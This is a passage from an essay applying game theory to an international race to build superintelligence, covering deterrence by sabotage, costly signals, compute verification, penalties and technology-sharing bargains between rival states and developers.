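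### Where the model could go wrong

In the model, a "pause" always ends with one country safely building superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman's security-seeker considers domination as bad as extinction. This country has W = 1 and C = 0 in the model, and it races against an equal rival because even a joint pause leaves it with a 50% chance of being dominated. In Katzke and Futerman's version, holding back means that nobody builds superintelligence, so the same country is content to wait.

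A pause that provides none of the possible benefits of superintelligence, such as new medicines, is worth less to a country that wants them. If a joint pause were worth 0.3 to each country instead of 0.5, the first threshold in the table would rise from 1.59 to about 3.2. Negotiators would therefore need to settle what happens when a pause ends, since frightened and greedy countries would want different outcomes.

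The 15% risk is also uncertain. Roussel and colleagues chose it after looking at surveys in which the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction at about 5%, and 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad. Those researchers were estimating the total risk from advanced AI, but the model requires only the risk that racing adds. If racing added 5 percentage points of risk and still sped a country up by the same amount, the threshold would be about 6.8, or about 38 if it added 1 point.

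Leaders disagree about this risk at least as much as researchers do. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is a hoax, as Trump says he does, won't pause however large C is. One such leader is enough to start a race. If one country has a C of 5 and an equal rival has a C of 1, the rival races regardless, and the first country then races too because its C is below 8.86.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger of AI more seriously. They cite public concern, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed in Britain in 2023, and the safety institutes that several countries then set up. This evidence shows that official concern did grow, but the American government's conduct in 2026 is a strong reason to doubt that the trend has continued. Roussel and colleagues themselves note that leaders facing elections may act against their country's long-term interest.

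The model also has only two players. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more would make a pause harder, citing "Racing to the Precipice", though models of competing developers give conflicting results about the effect of having more developers. "Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race" argues that the least cautious developer may decide the result for everyone, whatever the payoffs are. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that their system was safe, there would be a 41% chance that at least one went ahead. The paper cites a survey that counted 72 projects to build artificial general intelligence in 37 countries in 2020, although very few of them could compete with the leaders now.

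Finally, the model doesn't allow either side to promise a pause and then race in secret. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think fear of secret work would ruin a voluntary pause, because each side would carry on in case the other did. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and that checks don't have to be perfect in a trust game. Either view could be right, depending on how much the two sides fear catastrophe. Inspections that left each country only 60% sure the other had paused would be enough if C were 5, but not if it were 2. Checks would become less reliable if developers learned to train such systems with less computing power or in many small data centres.

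### Restraint without trust

Hendrycks and colleagues think states can restrain each other without trust. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that might produce superintelligence, because the system would endanger them whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the "mutual assured destruction" that deterred nuclear war. The attacks could begin with spying and hidden tampering, then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, with missiles as a last resort. A state that expected such sabotage would have little reason to start the project.

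In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, racing alone is worth 5 and joint restraint is worth 3. If sabotage leaves the racer with nothing, a chance of sabotage above 40% makes racing alone worth less than 3. The greed incentive is then negative, even if the racer is as greedy as before. The fear incentive also shrinks if a country that holds back knows it can disable a rival that races. The threat of sabotage could therefore deter both greedy and frightened states from racing.

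Hendrycks and colleagues say deterrence can work without long treaty negotiations, as long as states recognise their situation. But they also want each side to make clear how it would respond to a dangerous project, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection, so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial data centre by mistake. Countries would have to agree on much of this, so deterrence still requires cooperation.

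Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of an attack to keep the peace, but Katzke and Futerman fear that the same attack could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether deterrence or an unrestrained race would carry the greater risk of nuclear escalation. They point out that if data centres became very hard to hack, missiles would be the only threat left. Sabotage also wouldn't stop researchers from finding more efficient methods, so it could delay superintelligence but probably not prevent it. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades either.

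Deterrence also works only on leaders who believe in it. "Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race" argues that neither the United States nor China is likely to risk war with a nuclear power over computing that appears harmless, especially while its leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. Leaders who think so will neither threaten a rival's project convincingly nor expect an attack on their own. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the AI powers were already in the standoff. But when OpenAI and Anthropic held back in the autumn of 2026, neither said it feared foreign sabotage of its data centres.

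## Which measures suit which motive

A threat to sabotage data centres might stop a greedy rival, but it might persuade a frightened one that it has to win quickly. Anyone trying to slow the race can therefore err by threatening a frightened rival or by failing to threaten a greedy one. Jervis described both mistakes in a 1976 book, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout for a course on American foreign policy, compares them.

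In the *spiral model*, a state punishes a rival to improve its behaviour, but the rival becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The state decides it was too lenient and punishes the rival again. In the *deterrence model*, a state makes a concession, and the rival takes it as weakness and demands more. If the state finally stands firm, the rival may think it is bluffing and go far enough to start a war.

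Jervis illustrates the thinking behind each mistake. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that NATO threatened only aggressors, and suggested that any country objecting to it must have a guilty conscience. A state that reasons like this will take a frightened rival's complaints as proof of bad intentions. British leaders made the opposite mistake in the 1930s. Partly because of their views about what had caused the First World War, they believed Hitler's grievances were limited and legitimate, so they tried to conciliate him.

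Whether a developer does better by reassuring its rival or threatening it depends on how likely the rival is to be greedy. The table gives invented payoffs to the developer for each choice.

| | The rival is a security-seeker | The rival is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Reassure** | 3 | 0 |
| **Threaten** | 1 | 2 |

If the rival is 40% likely to be a security-seeker, reassurance is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and a threat is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6. Reassurance is better if that probability is above 50%. But if a greedy rival could use the concession to take a permanent lead, so that reassuring it was worth −6 instead of 0, the developer would need to be 80% sure that the rival was a security-seeker before choosing reassurance.

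The MIT handout warns against conceding resources that strengthen a rival, because the rival can then take what it couldn't before. Advanced chips are such a resource, but an emergency telephone line is not. The handout also says that some aggressors don't know they are aggressors, and that conciliation may be safer with them.

### Signals that cost something

A developer can also look for better evidence of what its rival wants. Suppose 90% of security-seekers would accept intrusive inspection of their data centres, as would 30% of greedy actors, hoping to hide their work. Out of 100 possible rivals, 40 are security-seekers, of whom 36 accept, and 60 are greedy, of whom 18 accept. A rival that accepts therefore has a 36/54, or 67%, chance of being a security-seeker. With the payoffs in the table, reassurance is now worth 2 and a threat about 1.3, so reassurance becomes the better choice.

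A refusal would lower the chance that the rival is a security-seeker from 40% to 4/46, or about 9%. This assumes that few security-seekers refuse. If half of them would refuse inspection to protect military or commercial secrets, a refusal would lower the chance only to 32%, and acceptance would raise it only to 53%. Inspectors who can protect secrets learn more about motives, because a security-seeker has less reason to turn them away.

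Accepting inspection is a *costly signal*, an act that a security-seeker can tolerate but a greedy actor would rather avoid. Kydd (2000) concludes in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that such signals can work if trustworthy actors will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. He discusses the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

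The size of the first step matters a lot in Kydd's theory. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) uses a two-round version. A security-seeker gets 2 from joint restraint and 1 from exploiting the other player, and a greedy player gets the reverse. Either type gets −1 if exploited and 0 if both players race. The first round counts α times as much as the second.

Suppose each player thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is a security-seeker. A greedy player that races at once expects to gain 2α/3. If it pretends to be harmless instead, it expects to lose α/3 in the first round and gain 2/3 in the second by exploiting the other's trust, so pretending is better if α is below 2/3. A security-seeker that races at once expects to gain α/3. If it holds back instead, it expects to break even in the first round and gain 2/3 in the second, so holding back is at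 least as good as racing if α is no more than 2.

A first step would therefore separate the two types if it were at least two-thirds as important as what follows, and at most twice as important. If the chance that the other is a security-seeker were only 10%, the step would have to be between one-fifth and one-quarter as important. A suitable step always exists in theory, but deep distrust makes it small and easy to miss.

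Yoder and Haynes tested this with 321 participants, almost all undergraduates, who played for up to $1 in the second round. The results partly support the theory. Security-seekers sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals when the first round counted a fifth as much as the second, and nearly 85% when it counted twice as much. Pairs of security-seekers cooperated most often in the second round when the first round was moderately important.

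But they cooperated much less often than Kydd's model predicts. When players began with a one-in-three chance of meeting a security-seeker, pairs of security-seekers failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time, even with first steps of middling importance. Governments will probably find cooperation harder, because these players knew the exact payoffs and the odds. Reassurance can help frightened rivals, but a single well-chosen gesture is unlikely to end a race between rivals who start out deeply suspicious.

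### What inspectors could check

The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, expects an AI treaty to need a mixture of inspection systems like those used under earlier treaties. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors watched a missile plant in Utah while Americans watched one in the Soviet Union. The centre compares this with inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out about 3,000 checks a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

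Inspectors can count the chips in a large data centre more easily than they can establish what the chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) finds that many ideal technical solutions don't exist yet, though physical inspection can often substitute for them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (University of Oxford, 2025) estimates that countries could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to install special hardware and build a shared data centre that both sides trusted. The Oxford report describes much poorer prospects for verifying rules on AI in weapons and mobile devices.

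In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, proposes that developers keep records of their computations that they couldn't alter later. Inspectors would choose some records at random and repeat the computations. If 1% of the records were false, 300 random checks would find at least one false record about 95% of the time.

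This works only if repeating a computation gives exactly the same result. A commenter on the online version of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* objects that engineers have shown this only for one model answering questions, not for every training run across a fleet of data centres. A small software change anywhere could alter the result, and an honest developer might then appear to be cheating.

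Methods for checking secrets without revealing them are more developed. According to Lawfare, the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a system that lets every party inspect code before it runs on their private data. Hostile states are a harder case, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against them. It adds that AI's abilities are growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

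Governments have done less than researchers. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the US-China channel for warning of AI incidents, which officials discussed in September, was not operating by mid-November. Officials relied mostly on direct contact. If the two countries agreed to slow down, they could probably watch each other's largest data centres but couldn't yet prove to each other what was running inside.

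### Making racing unprofitable

A greedy developer will hold back only if it expects to lose something by racing. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a developer gains 2 by racing if the other side holds back (the greed incentive) and 1 if the other side races (the fear incentive). A guaranteed penalty above 2 for racing therefore makes restraint the best choice in both cases.

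A smaller penalty can remove the fear incentive to race but leave the greed incentive. With a penalty of 1.5, racing alone is worth 3.5, still more than the 3 from joint restraint, but joint racing is worth −0.5, less than holding back alone. The game becomes chicken, in which trust encourages racing because a player who expects the other to hold back does better by racing.

Sharing profits can work like a penalty. If a developer that raced alone had to give its rival more than 2 of its 5, it would do better to hold back. The rival would also have less to fear, because it would get more than 2 instead of nothing if it held back alone. One rule can therefore reduce both greed and fear as motives to race. However, the money would be hard to collect from a winner that had become too powerful to sue.

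Limits on computing power reduce how far a cheat can get before others notice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the number of calculations used to train a model, restrict dangerous research and track AI chips. People could keep using current AI systems. If such limits cut T, the payoff from racing alone, from 5 to 2.5, racing alone would be worth less than joint restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust game. Each side would still have reason to comply only if it thought the other was at least two-thirds likely to do so.

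The United States and China would have to punish each other, by resuming the race. This can be enough if they meet the same choice again and again. Let *w* be the weight that a country gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. Suppose both countries hold back until one of them races, after which both race forever. A country that holds back gets 3 every round, worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total. One that races gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Restraint is at least as good if *w* is at least

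(T − R) / (T − P) = 2/4 = 1/2.

This assumes that each country is sure the other has adopted the same policy. If each gives even odds that the other will either retaliate in this way or race from the start, holding back risks getting S in the first round. The required weight rises to

1 − (R − P) / (T − S) = 1 − 2/5 = 3/5.

The fear of being exploited now affects the result, even if both countries are greedy. If being left behind were worth −5 instead of 0, the required weight would be 4/5, but it would still be 1/2 for a country sure that its rival will cooperate. Measures that make falling behind less harmful can therefore help to restrain greedy countries too.

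The weight also depends on how likely a next round is. If there were a 50% chance each year that somebody won the race for good, the weight could be at most 0.5 for a country that checked compliance once a year. With monthly checks, the chance that the race ended before the next check would be about 6%, and the weight could be as high as 0.94. Jervis similarly recommends dividing a large bargain into small ones, so that neither side can gain or lose much from one betrayal.

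Small steps make an agreement easier to enforce, but they may reveal little about motives, because even a greedy country loses little by keeping a trivial promise. Two years of compliance with minor rules wouldn't show that a country would obey a major one. So the punishment for breaking a major rule has to be ready before that rule comes into force.

### Letting nobody come second

Status-seekers may reject a slowdown that leaves them behind, even if it would make them richer and safer. Their response depends largely on what negotiators mean by an equal pace. Suppose the leader has a capability of 100 and the challenger 80, on some agreed scale.

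| Rule for the coming year | Leader | Challenger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each may improve by 10% | 110 | 88 | 22 |
| Each may improve by 10 points | 110 | 90 | 20 |
| Neither may pass 110 | 110 | Up to 110 | 0 or more |

Limiting both sides to the same percentage growth sounds equal but widens the absolute gap between them. A common ceiling gives the challenger equal status, which the Washington treaty's ratio didn't give Japan, but it requires the leader to let its rival catch up. A leader that cares about rank will want some other distinction in return, such as hosting the inspection agency.

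A joint project, like the moon expedition that Kennedy proposed to the Soviet Union, lets both sides come first. But status-seekers don't value shared gains very much. In the trust game with *b* = 0.5 (each developer subtracts half its rival's payoff from its own), joint restraint is worth half a unit less than racing alone. A joint project would have to give each side one extra unit to make restraint as good as racing, because envy would halve the value of that gain. Honour for restraint would need to be worth only half a unit, assuming neither side envied the other's honour.

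Joint projects might also change how rivals feel about each other. Jervis notes that each side gains twice from cooperation when it is glad to see the other prosper. Such goodwill would make *b* negative. He adds that other countries have sometimes disapproved of exploitation, so a cheat can lose prestige as well as gain it. Publishing the names of those who break an agreement could therefore punish status-seekers, provided that the people they want to impress care about the breach.

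### Permission to slow down together

If competition itself drives the race, developers need a limit that binds all of them. They can ask lawmakers for one or try to agree on one themselves, but an agreement among competitors may be illegal. According to the legal commentary site Mondaq, American competition officials doubt that AI companies need a special exemption to cooperate on safety. Companies can already ask the Justice Department to review a proposed collaboration, and the department was considering new guidance.

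The most likely template for that guidance is a 2014 policy on sharing information about cyberattacks. It covers technical warnings and defences, so it would fit reports of dangerous model behaviour well. A joint decision about how fast to develop models or when to release them is closer to an agreement to limit output. Guidance also can't create an exemption, and customers could still sue. Guidance might therefore help companies make racing safer, but a joint slowdown would probably require a statute. If the statute set the limit, the companies wouldn't have to agree on one.

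Sharing safety knowledge is easier to permit, but it may do less good than it seems. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that choose between more powerful and safer versions of a technology. Suppose the safer version has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and the powerful one 40%, and both states choose the safer one. If research cuts the powerful version's risk to 20%, both may switch to it, and the danger doubles. Further research would eventually bring that risk below 10%. Safety research is more likely to reduce the danger between bitter enemies, because they would choose the powerful version even without it.

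### Sharing technology in return for restraint

In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and countries with them promised to share civilian nuclear technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, asks whether a leader in AI could offer a laggard a similar bargain. The leader would keep sharing older discoveries as long as the laggard stayed out of the race for the most powerful systems. If either side broke the bargain, both would race.

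A deal to pay the laggard in cash instead of sharing technology can unravel. The leader pulls further ahead each year and will stop paying once the laggard can no longer catch up. The laggard foresees this and plans to start racing just before then. The leader foresees that too and plans to stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at every earlier date, so they never make a deal. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its promise.

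The gap between the leader and the laggard has to be the right size. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the bargain holds when the leader is two discoveries ahead. At one discovery, the laggard would rather try to win, and at three or more, the leader doesn't fear the laggard enough to share. When they make losing the race less harmful, no gap works, because the leader has too little to fear from a race. They also find that the bargain can survive when one side can't see whether the other is cheating, for instance if secret research would take a long time to succeed or would probably cause an accident that revealed it.

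The treaty's record moderately supports this idea. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. Countries without weapons resisted the first American and Soviet drafts, which would have permanently divided the world into countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them, and won promises of civilian technology. Stafford and Trager cite research that found countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, while countries that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. Alliances that protected countries without weapons also helped limit the spread, so the bargain was not the only cause.

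A bargain like this suits a greedy laggard that would rather have useful technology now than a small chance of winning later. It suits a frightened laggard less well, because the leader is still free to build the most powerful system first and might then dominate it. A status-seeking laggard would object to staying in second place permanently. The bargain removes a competitor and may let the leader take more care, but it is a joint slowdown only if the leader accepts limits too. The American licences for H200 sales to China are not such a bargain, since China has promised no restraint in return.

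### If the motive turns out to be different

Negotiators will often be wrong about a rival's motive, so they need measures that work even when they are wrong. The table compares reassurance with penalties of different sizes, assuming that inspectors catch every cheat and the same rule applies to both sides. The security-seeker plays the trust game (T = 2), and the other two play the prisoner's dilemma (T = 5). For the status-seeker, *b* = 0.5.

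| The rival is | Reassurance alone | Penalty of 1.5 | Penalty of 2.5 | Penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A security-seeker | Works if trust passes 50% | Works | Works | Works |
| Greedy | Fails | Fails (chicken) | Works | Works |
| A status-seeker | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |

Large penalties can harm developers who comply, because inspectors make mistakes. If inspectors catch 90% of cheats and wrongly accuse 10% of those who comply, a penalty has to exceed 2.5 to deter greed, and an honest developer loses about 0.25 on average. If they catch only 50% and wrongly accuse 30%, the penalty has to exceed 10, and an honest developer loses about 3 on average, which is everything it gains from joint restraint. A frightened government would see such a system as a trap, and threatening it with even larger penalties would start the spiral that Jervis described.

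A reward that stops when a country races gives the same incentive and is less threatening. If each side received benefits worth 2.5 while it held back, holding back would be worth 5.5 if the other side also held back and 2.5 if the other side raced. Racing would still be worth 5 and 1 in those two cases, so both greedy and frightened countries would do better by holding back. A country that lost the benefits through a false accusation would be no worse off than it was without the agreement. However, somebody has to provide the benefits, and a greedy country that starts racing will keep any knowledge it has already received.

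The most robust package therefore combines inspection that protects secrets, a common ceiling on training, and benefits that stop when a country breaks the rules. Inspection reassures a frightened rival and makes it harder for a greedy one to cheat. A common ceiling spares both countries the insult of an official second place, and each can impose it on all its companies by law. Both sides can begin with frequent checks on their largest data centres, where inspectors are least likely to make mistakes. Medicines and other finished products are safer early rewards than chips or model weights, which a rival could use to race if it turned out to be greedy.
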